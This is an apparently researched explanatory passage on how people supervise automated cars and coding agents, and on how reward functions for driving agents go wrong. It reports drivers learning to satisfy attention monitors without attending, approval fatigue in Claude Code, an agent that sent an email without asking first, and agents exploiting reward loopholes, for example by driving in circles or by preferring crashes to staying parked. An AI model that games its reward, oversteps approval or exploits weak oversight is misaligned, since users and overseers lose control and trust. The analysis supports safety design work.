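In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) filmed 29 people in the Boston area who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise. The researchers recorded how often drivers ate, groomed themselves, handled a phone or did anything else that needed their hands and eyes. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups.

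| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Software | Original | More continuous steering | More continuous steering and stronger warnings |
| What the training stressed | The system's limits | The system's limits | The system's benefits |
| Time spent on distracting tasks, with and without automation | 13.4% | 11.8% | 22.6% |
| Distraction with Pilot Assist in weeks 3 and 4, compared with weeks 1 and 2 | Higher | Higher | About the same |

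All three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than when driving unaided. Group C was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system, according to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Group C had the strongest warnings, so even these did not ensure attention. We can't say that they increased distraction, because group C also had different training and the researchers had recruited its drivers for their highway mileage.

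The drivers also chose when to switch the system on. Someone who wanted to eat may have turned on Pilot Assist first, in which case some of the distraction would have happened anyway. This is a less convincing explanation for the rise over time in groups A and B, unless those drivers also learned to put off such activities until Pilot Assist was on.

In the other study that IIHS describes, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot measured attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a reminder, followed by increasingly urgent alarms. As a last resort, it stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. For about half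 of the warnings, the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough to register.

Between the first week and the fourth, drivers learned how to stop the alerts without paying more attention. The rate of reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which reminders escalated fell by 64%. Yet around the time of each reminder, drivers looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. They also let go of the wheel sooner after each alert ended.

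One person caused 12 of the study's 16 lockouts, so the exact percentages are not very informative. But both studies found that behaviour changed within a month, which a model that assumes users don't learn cannot account for. If a designer trained an agent on recordings of these drivers from the first week, its driver model would be outdated by the fourth. The reminders also had the same weakness as a badly written reward function, because they used a nudge of the wheel as a sign of attention and drivers learned to nudge it without being attentive.

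### How long it takes to take over

The Tesla drivers typically responded to a reminder in about three seconds, but nudging a wheel is much easier than dealing with an emergency. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of takeovers. The average takeover time was a little under three seconds, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from under one second to nearly 20. People took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and responded faster when the situation was urgent.

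Drivers can have their hands on the wheel without having full control. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after a takeover. This fits Bainbridge's claim that rebuilding awareness takes time, although drivers can brake before they can steer smoothly.

Many of these experiments also time the driver's response from a warning. If the system doesn't detect the danger, it gives no warning, and the driver has to notice the problem before responding.

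### Two crashes with a driver monitor running

This happened twice in early 2024 with Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated both crashes (NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026)). A camera in the car tracked the driver's gaze, but the system counted drivers as distracted only after they had looked away for five straight seconds, and even a brief glance at the road restarted the count.

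In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a car that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the stopped car's driver. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford driver repeatedly looked at the navigation screen, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, and at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The Ford's driver monitor had issued alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, but it issued none in the last five seconds and rated the driver as attentive with medium to high confidence. The driver later told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road".

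In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit two stationary cars and killed their drivers. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and had probably been using a phone. The car's driver-monitoring system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

Investigators choose serious crashes, so these two cases can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. They show, however, that neither the driver's own account nor the monitor's rating is a reliable record of attention. An agent that used such a rating to decide how much to rely on the driver would have relied on the San Antonio driver just before the crash.

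### Mistaken beliefs about the system

Above 65 mph, the Ford's adaptive cruise control was designed not to slow down for a stationary vehicle, meaning one its sensors had never registered as moving. Ford chose this to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. According to the NTSB, the owner's manual warned that cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system" but did not mention this limit. A driver who had seen the car stop behind a stationary queue at 50 mph could reasonably expect it to do the same at 75. The car also had automatic emergency braking, but Ford did not expect that to work reliably at such speeds in the dark either.

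Another kind of mistake is mode confusion, believing that the automation is in one mode when it is in another. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 let their plane get too slow on approach to San Francisco, partly because one of them had unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control. Three passengers died in the resulting crash.

Drivers can now be confused in similar ways. BlueCruise has a hands-free mode and a hands-on mode, and it switches to hands-on if the driver accelerates past 80 mph. In about ten minutes of data from the San Antonio trip, the car changed several times between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise. Twice, it alerted the driver to hold the wheel as it left hands-free mode. The driver did so within two seconds both times, so there is no sign that mode confusion caused this crash.

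Some people form mistaken beliefs about a driving system before they get into the car. In a study published in 2020, Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. The survey measured first impressions rather than owners' behaviour, but it suggests that a system's name can undermine some of the instructions in its manual.

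### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

People can also be wrong about their own driving. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*, Basu and colleagues (2017) had people drive in a simulator and later experience several automated driving styles, including their own. Participants tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. They tended to choose the style they believed was theirs, but they drove more aggressively than that. Their preferences also varied with the situation.

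Results were more mixed in a later simulator study by Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems (2018). Younger drivers were more comfortable with a familiar driving style, while older drivers preferred a faster, less familiar one. Older people may drive slowly to compensate for slower reactions, and so have no reason to want a machine to drive slowly.

Both studies suggest that an agent should not simply imitate its user. A recording of someone's driving reflects their skill, mood and reaction time, and may not match how they want to be driven. Asking people to describe their driving would not have worked for Basu's participants either. Letting users try a few styles and rate the ride seems safer, although a preference formed in a short simulator session could change after a month of commuting.

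### Who answers for a crash

The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both Ford crashes, and linked it to overreliance on the automation. It also listed the car's design as a contributing factor, because the system could not detect and respond to the stationary car in San Antonio and allowed excessive speed in a work zone in Philadelphia. Ford told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Ford's statement is compatible with the NTSB's findings, because equipment can work as intended and still contribute to a death if its designers expected drivers to pay more attention than they do.

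On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). The driver told deputies that an automated driving assistance system was in use (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). The following month, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported that a driver had overridden the system in a fatal crash that appears to be the same one. Prosecutors charged the driver in the Katy crash with manslaughter (Global News, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home*, 2026).

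A driver can override a system that is switched on, so both accounts may be true. To assign responsibility fairly, investigators need to know whether the driver or the system chose the last action, and what the driver believed the car was doing. Cars record who acted last much better than they record what the driver believed, but even that record is sometimes poor. One of the Ford's modules failed to record the San Antonio crash, and no federal rule requires carmakers to record whether partial automation was on.

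US regulators have also begun to examine the manufacturer's part. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes two investigations of Full Self-Driving by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. One, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars, several crashes and more than 50 reports of traffic violations. The other, which the agency escalated in March 2026, covers 3.2 million cars and concerns whether the system fails to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. A member of Congress has also asked the government to act on 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. Tesla says that its systems require fully attentive drivers. That defines the driver's role, but it is a weak defence of the design if the manufacturer can foresee that many drivers will not pay full attention. An inattentive driver may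 take all the blame, a problem that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone".

### Whether the gains outweigh the lapses

Handing over control could still make driving safer if the system prevents more crashes than inattention causes. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) tested this by comparing crash rates for Nissan Rogues and BMWs with different equipment. IIHS (2024) gives the results for the Rogues, based on police reports from 17 states.

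| Equipment on the Nissan Rogue | Front-to-rear crash rate, compared with cars without these features |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| ProPILOT Assist, which adds lane centring | 62% lower |

Cicchino found reasons to doubt the apparent safety advantage of partial automation. The advantage was as large on slow roads, where people have little reason to use the system, as on fast ones. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were also more likely to have good headlights, and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark. In the BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on crashes caused by a car drifting out of its lane. The institute's president called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

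The evidence does not show that partial automation is harmful either. The records did not show whether the system was on when a crash happened, and the cars dated from 2013 to 2019. The lack of a clear effect could mean that the systems changed little, or that lapses of attention offset a real benefit.

A decline in the driver's attention could cancel out the benefit of a better system. Suppose a system makes 10 dangerous errors per 100,000 miles and the driver catches 90% of them, which leaves 1. An improved system makes only 2, but its driver has stopped watching closely and catches 60%, which leaves 0.8. The system makes 80% fewer errors, but the number the driver misses falls by only 20%. If the driver caught only 40%, 1.2 errors would remain and the improved system would be more dangerous than the original. These numbers are invented, because neither the studies of attention nor the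 studies of crashes measured what share of errors drivers catch.

Manufacturers' crash reports can't settle the question yet, because manufacturers differ in how they learn of crashes. The NTSB found that Tesla accounted for about 85% of the Level 2 incidents reported to the regulator from July 2021 to December 2025. But Tesla's cars report many crashes automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later.

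### People who supervise computer agents

Users of coding agents also supervise less closely as they gain experience, at least for individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, which at that time required users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. People with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

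Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people no longer approving every step and instead intervening when something needs correcting. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasises that they don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the rate nearly doubled but the agent still finished about 91% of turns without interruption. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

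Interruptions are also a poor measure of safety checks. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. A user who relies on those questions leaves part of the job of noticing problems to the agent.

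Step-by-step approval may provide little protection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company later hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them (Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline Bainbridge would have predicted. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its own product.

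Real users approve 97% of permission requests, though this doesn't prove they are careless, since most commands are safe. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. So people seem able to use judgement when decisions are few and large enough to think about.

Since August 2026, the automated check has been the default for many users. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This is sensible as a last resort, but it recreates Bainbridge's problem, because the user gets the unusual cases after a long stretch with nothing to approve.

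In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied how people feel about what an agent does for them. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks and rated each task from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
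| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 participants objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send it but still wanted "a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without permission even though it did the job well.

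Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than simply when the stakes are high. The assignment check had higher stakes but caused no such loss of trust. However, the agent only checked the assignment and left the student to submit it. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so the email's quality may explain some of the distrust. Twenty students are too few to separate these explanations, but the students clearly did not want the same level of autonomy for every task.

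A designer might respond by making people watch sensitive steps. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 22 agent systems, describes a "watch mode" that requires the user's direct supervision when an agent handles something like banking or email. It warns that users may still become complacent or distracted, like inattentive drivers with their hands on the wheel.

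### What the agent's objective has to allow for

None of these studies tested an agent trained to expect such users, so the lessons for its objective are inferences. The simplest concerns delay. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second is approaching stopped traffic and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs about 56 metres to stop once braking starts. If the driver takes over 2.7 seconds after a warning, the car needs 137 metres in total, but if the driver takes 6 seconds, it needs 236. An agent trained only with drivers who respond at average speed could learn to warn at 150 metres, which is too late for the slower driver. Training should therefore include slow responses, with a crash penalty large enough that the agent doesn't improve its average result by warning too late for drivers who respond slowly.

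Inattention is harder to allow for because it depends on the agent's own record. If the simulated driver always catches mistakes, the agent will have little reason to avoid them. In a more realistic model, the driver would be less likely to notice an error the longer the agent had gone without one. An agent rewarded for keeping the driver attentive could learn to drive slightly badly. Bainbridge warned against a similar idea, adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system.

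People's mistaken beliefs about the agent make their actions harder for it to interpret. A driver who doesn't brake may be content with the car's speed, or may wrongly believe that the car is about to brake. The agent should not count on the driver to brake unless it has made clear that it won't do so itself. A computer agent that has drafted an email faces the same ambiguity when its user says nothing. If it were rewarded only for finished tasks, it would have a reason to send the email anyway. A penalty for taking irreversible steps without asking would give it a reason to show the user the draft first. This check would only help if the agent asked rarely enough that people read what they approve.

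## Checking a reward function written by hand

A penalty for sending an email without asking works only if it is the right size. If it is too small, the agent will send the email anyway, and if it is too large, the agent will ask about everything. Designers of driving agents face this problem with many aims at once. They want the car to arrive, avoid collisions, obey the law, save fuel and keep its passengers comfortable, but they have to combine these aims into a single reward for each step of training.

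Designers usually measure each aim, multiply it by a weight and add up the results, as the traffic-smoothing team did. If a kilometre of progress adds 1 point and a hard brake subtracts 0.1, the designer has decided that a kilometre of progress is worth ten hard brakes.

Even a single aim can be hard to measure. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares two taxi services. One always drops its passengers halfway to their destination. The other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. If progress means the share of the route covered, both services average 50%, but the researchers would much rather use the one that cancels.

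### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers, published between 2017 and 2020, on training driving agents with reinforcement learning. They studied ten in depth, and for nine of those they had to write to the researchers for missing details. They drew up eight checks, most of which a designer can do on paper before training anything.

| Check | What the designer asks | What a failure means |
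|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of a result? | Flaw |
| Order of preference | Does it rank two drives differently from how people would? | Flaw |
| Risk tolerance | How often can the agent crash before staying parked scores higher? | Flaw |
| Loopholes | Does the trained agent earn points by doing something unwanted? | Flaw |
| Missing terms | Do people care about an outcome that has no effect on the score? | Warning |
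| Double counting | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | Warning |
| Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the reward until the agent behaved well? | Warning |
| Incomplete description | Has the designer left out the formula, the length of a time step, how runs end or how much future rewards count? | Warning |

### Reward shaping

An agent that earns points only for arriving may drive for a long time in training before it earns any. Designers therefore add points for behaviour that usually helps, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Knox and colleagues found this practice, called reward shaping, in 13 of the 19 papers. Some of the rewards penalised changing lanes, and one penalised any steering away from straight ahead.

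These hints can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose an agent loses 0.5 points per second for each metre it is from the lane centre, and 10 points for a collision. If it moves over by 1.5 metres for four seconds to pass a cyclist, it loses 3 points. If it stays in the lane centre and squeezes past, it has a 20% chance of a collision and loses 2 points on average, so squeezing past scores higher. Without the lane-centre hint, the agent would score higher by giving the cyclist room.

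Hints can also create loopholes. An agent that earns points for moving forward and loses none for moving back may drive in circles and never arrive. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a badly specified task, not to a fault in the learning algorithm. A better algorithm would therefore not fix the problem, and might find the loophole sooner.

There is a safe way to give hints. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

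bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If γ = 1 and the potential is minus the number of kilometres left to drive, the car gains a point for each kilometre it gets closer and loses a point for each kilometre it moves away, so a full circle earns nothing. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that in runs that never end, bonuses of this kind don't change the ranking of all behaviours, provided the behaviours start from the same situations. For trips that do end, every ending must also have the same potential, or the agent could keep most of the bonus by crashing near its destination.

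Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in depth used shaping, but none separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints were safe. Shaping is still common. For example, *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises distance from the lane centre. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes shaping as useful until there is a better method, but warns that it can leave an agent stuck behind slow cars.

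### Crashing or staying parked

People find it easier to say which of two drives is better than to score a single drive. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the car that crashed the higher return. Here are the returns for four of the nine.

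| Task and year | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Junction, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the 2017 task, the agent earned a point for every metre. By the time it crashed, it had 500 points for distance and 3 for speed. It then lost 2 points for leaving its lane and, by Knox and colleagues' account, 0.00002 for the crash.

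These returns depend on assumed speeds and distances, and one of the seven papers was about a racing game. All nine reward functions gave arriving a higher score than crashing, so none of them would lead an agent to crash if it could drive safely. But with most of them, an agent that was likely to crash would have no reason to stay parked or hand the car back.

As with the early traffic-smoothing controllers, penalties can make a crash during a trip score better than avoiding one. The roundabout agent lost 1 point per second and 10 points for a collision, so waiting behind a permanent obstacle for more than about ten seconds would lose more points than hitting it.

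### How much risk a reward accepts

The junction reward passes this test, but it may still accept far too much risk. To find out how much, let p be the share of trips that succeed, and suppose that the rest end in a crash. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

p × (return for arriving) + (1 − p) × (return for crashing) = return for staying parked

which gives

p = (parked − crash) / (arriving − crash)

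This value of p is the indifference point. If a larger share of trips succeeds, the agent earns more by driving.

Suppose arriving earns 100 points, a crash loses 10 and staying parked earns 0. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected reward when the probability of arriving, p, is 10/110, or about 9%, which means ten crashes for every arrival. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, the car covers 10 km on the successful trip and 50 km on the other ten, so it crashes once per 6 km. A penalty for delay makes this worse. If staying parked lost 5 points, p would fall to about 4.5%.

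A designer can instead start from an acceptable crash rate and work out the penalty. At one crash per million kilometres, the car completes about 100,000 trips for each crash. These trips earn 100 points each, so the crash penalty must be about 10 million points to cancel out their reward. A penalty of 10 points is too small by a factor of a million.

Knox and colleagues compared the crash rates that the published rewards allowed with the rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, which they estimated by multiplying the ordinary rate for that age by 37. All nine rewards allowed a higher rate than the drunk teenagers'. The strictest allowed a collision about every kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the teenagers' rate.

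That comparison is somewhat unfair. The most cautious reward came from a task with 40-metre drives through junctions and bends full of pedestrians, where collisions are more likely than on an average kilometre, and the human figures include only crashes reported to the police. But neither difference seems likely to explain a factor of 2,000.

Researchers still use small collision penalties. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains two simulated driving agents with fixed rewards. Both agents gain 2 points for reaching the goal, but one loses 0.5 points for a collision and the other loses 3. If a trip ends at the first collision, and we ignore the other reward terms, their indifference points are 20% and 60%, respectively. These agents serve only as baselines in a simulator, but anyone who reused their rewards for a real car would accept a crash on a large share of trips.

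### Why not make the penalty huge?

A designer might object that a crash penalty of 10 million would teach the agent never to move. Early in training, an agent might complete half its trips. With a penalty of 10, it averages 45 points a trip and keeps practising. With a penalty of 10 million, it averages about −5 million, so it learns to stay parked and stops practising.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they don't think it justifies a lenient reward. Staying off the road is the right policy for an agent that can't yet drive well enough. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The small penalty is a temporary form of shaping, and it stops affecting which behaviour is best once the penalty reaches its true value.

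This is a good answer in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it. Also, an agent that crashes once per million kilometres will hardly ever receive the penalty in training, so designers would probably have to start many runs just before a likely crash, as Oh and colleagues did for their racing filter.

Another option is to rank safety above the other aims instead of adding them all into one score. The agent then compares actions on safety first and considers comfort only if they are about equally safe, so no amount of comfort can make up for a crash. However, the designer still has to decide what counts as "about equally safe", and a strict order can't treat two aims as equally important. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) proposes a method for training driving agents with ordered aims.

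### Missing terms and double counting

If a reward function leaves out an outcome, the agent gives that outcome no weight. An agent rewarded for progress, with no term for comfort, may accelerate and brake hard all the way to the destination. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, list nine papers on driving agents whose reward functions have no comfort term. They also found that the reward functions they reviewed consistently left out economic factors such as fuel, although fuel was central to the traffic-smoothing rewards.

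A reward function can include a term but define it too crudely. Many of the rewards in their review subtract the same amount for any collision, so a scrape at walking pace is penalised as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. One paper instead used a penalty of 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed in metres per second. The penalty is then 1,500 points for a collision at 1 metre per second and 100,500 for one at 10 metres per second.

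Double counting is harder to spot. Suppose a reward includes a penalty for collisions, which covers damage to the car, and another for repair costs. A scrape that does $1,000 of damage then counts as $2,000, so the agent will try too hard to avoid it relative to harms that count only once. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, damage to other property and repairs to the car, and counting the repairs once.

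They also suggest measuring everything in money, so that the designer doesn't have to invent weights. Governments already do this for some outcomes. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $11.6 million, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. No comparable official price exists for frightening a passenger by braking late, so the designer would still have to estimate one. But a price in dollars is at least easier for outsiders to challenge than a weight of 0.05.

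### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers choose weights by training an agent, watching what it does and adjusting the reward. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way, and the traffic-smoothing reward went through four versions. This risks tailoring the reward to one learning algorithm, simulator and length of training. Knox and colleagues see no problem with adjusting hints that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, or with changing the reward because the agent's behaviour reveals a misunderstanding of the task.

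Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), tested how well people do this. They asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, to write a reward for a simple game. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and should spend as little time hungry as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The reward consists of just four numbers:

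| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

One participant wrote these numbers. Under them, the agent does best by standing at the water and drinking forever, because it collects 0.3 points at every step and avoids the risk of becoming thirsty on the way to the food. The ranking still looks sensible, since being neither hungry nor thirsty scores highest and being both scores lowest.

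Just over half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward function that gave the most reward to the wrong behaviour for at least one arrangement of the food and water. Booth and colleagues think this was mainly because participants rated each situation separately and forgot that the agent adds up its rewards over time. The participants had only an hour, but the task was also far simpler than driving. Nearly all (97%) added hints, although the available algorithms could learn the game without any.

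The study also found that a reward can work well with one algorithm and fail with another. Of the 22 participants whose rewards the researchers could assess for this, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate test, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards twice, changing only the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07).

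An incomplete description of a reward function is a warning sign because it can omit details that change how much a penalty counts. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely gave the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions for ending a run. With ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 10 million for a crash one minute away counts for only 24,000, or 0.24% of its stated value. A reader who isn't told the discount factor can't work this out.

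### What has changed since 2021

The figure of seven in nine describes papers from 2017 to 2020. In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues found that most designers still simply added their reward terms together, though they did not recalculate the figure. None of the rewards they reviewed adapted to the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road. Their review is not fully independent evidence, because it includes several of the same papers. Apart from the eight checks, which are manual, they found no general method for validating a reward function, and they called for an automatic one. They suggested starting with software that generates dangerous traffic situations and observing how the agent behaves.

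Some researchers now have AI agents write the reward code. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) does this for driving and rates each reward by how often the trained car completes its task. This saves labour, but it is still trial and error. If success rate is the only measure, a reward that produces a rough ride can score as well as one that produces a smooth ride. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* adds that rewards written by language models still reduce many aims to one number.

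Muslimani and colleagues' 2025 paper offers a way to score a reward before training. A person looks at pairs of drives and says which is better in each. The designer then works out which drive in each pair has the higher return. If there are no ties, the score is

(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

It ranges from −1, when the reward always disagrees with the person, to 1, when it always agrees.

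In the paper's example, arriving earns 10 points, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A car that arrives 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4 points, so it ranks above a parked car. A person would probably rank it below. The reward ranks the other five pairs of these four outcomes correctly, for a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. But each wrong pair lowers the score by the same amount, however serious the error. If that pair were the only wrong one among 100, the score would be 0.98, even though a car that crashes on one trip in ten would still rank above a parked one. Designers should therefore separately check the indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same average reward.

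The score seems to help designers. In one study, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning picked the better of two rewards 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander. Agents trained with the resulting rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen the score, and in 20% if not. With only five or six people in each group, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. The work was slow even with the score, taking an average of 44 adjustments, compared with 50 without it.

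The 2026 paper therefore also trains a network to find a reward that scores well. This removes the manual tuning but still needs people's judgements, and it is unclear how many. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the score predicted which racing agents would be preferred only after enough comparisons had accumulated. Its main experiments collected 10 comparisons per round for at most four rounds, probably too few for the score to help.

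### Reward reports

All of these checks take place before release, but a reward can become unsuitable afterwards. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a news service that rewards its system for clicks. Editors start writing headlines that attract more clicks, and the reward has no term for the damage this causes. Drivers who learn to satisfy an attention monitor without paying attention cause a similar problem.

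Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose that designers publish a document about what their system optimises and keep it up to date. A reward report explains why the designers chose the objective, whom it affects, how the system works and how they evaluated it. It also sets out maintenance plans and ends with a log of changes. Designers have to write down their assumptions and what evidence would count against them. Existing documents such as model cards, which describe a trained model at one point in time, do not usually include these assumptions and tests.

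The researchers wrote several sample reports, including one for an imaginary system that manages merging traffic. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) expresses the hope that such reports will eventually become part of official certification. These papers make a reasonable case for the reports but don't test whether they prevent harm. Companies may also be reluctant to reveal what they optimise.

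For a car, a useful report would state the crash rate above which staying parked scores higher than driving, and how much delay would cancel out the benefit of saving a litre of fuel. Buyers could then compare two cars without reading either reward formula. The report would also need results from tests of the finished agent, since a network trained with a good reward may still have learned something else.

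## What the agent learns from takeovers and overrides

A designer who can't write a good reward function may still be able to find someone who drives well. That person can watch the agent, take over when it makes a mistake and drive correctly for a few seconds. The takeover prevents a crash, but what the agent learns from it depends on how the designer uses the recording. The agent can copy what the person did, be penalized for needing help, or learn as if nobody had intervened. These choices produce agents that drive very differently.

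### Learning from a supervising driver

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained a simulated car without any reward function. A person sat at a steering wheel, watched the agent drive and pressed a paddle to take over. At each step the computer recorded the situation, the agent's preferred action and, during a takeover, the person's action. The method, known as HACO, uses these records in three ways:

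1. It raises the action value of what the person did and lowers the value of what the agent wanted to do instead.
2. It encourages the agent to vary its actions wherever the person lets it drive.
3. It penalises the agent at the first step of each takeover.

The penalty is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the agent's action and the person's. Each action is represented by an arrow that points sideways for steering, forwards for acceleration and backwards for braking. When the agent accelerates straight ahead and the person brakes, the arrows point in opposite directions and the penalty is 2. If the person instead steers without accelerating, the penalty is 1. If the person also accelerates straight ahead, but more gently, the penalty is 0, so the formula doesn't penalize disagreements about how hard to accelerate.

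Training HACO took 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person was in control for 8,316 of those steps. The trained agent then completed 83% of drives on roads it had not seen, without help. A standard reinforcement learning agent with a handwritten reward reached 82%, but it needed a million steps and had about 2,760 safety violations in training, compared with 30 for HACO. The person completed 98% of drives.

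Li and colleagues also tried giving every takeover the same penalty, and the trained agent never moved from its starting point. They attribute this to people's reaction times. If the agent drifts towards a barrier but has begun to steer away by the time the person reacts, a fixed penalty punishes the correct action. HACO's penalty is small in that case because the person and the agent are steering the same way.

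When the researchers removed the penalty altogether, the agent drove straight for the edge of the road. In training, driving toward the edge had made the person take over, and the person's actions had high values. They ran each test only once, but neither agent completed a single drive.

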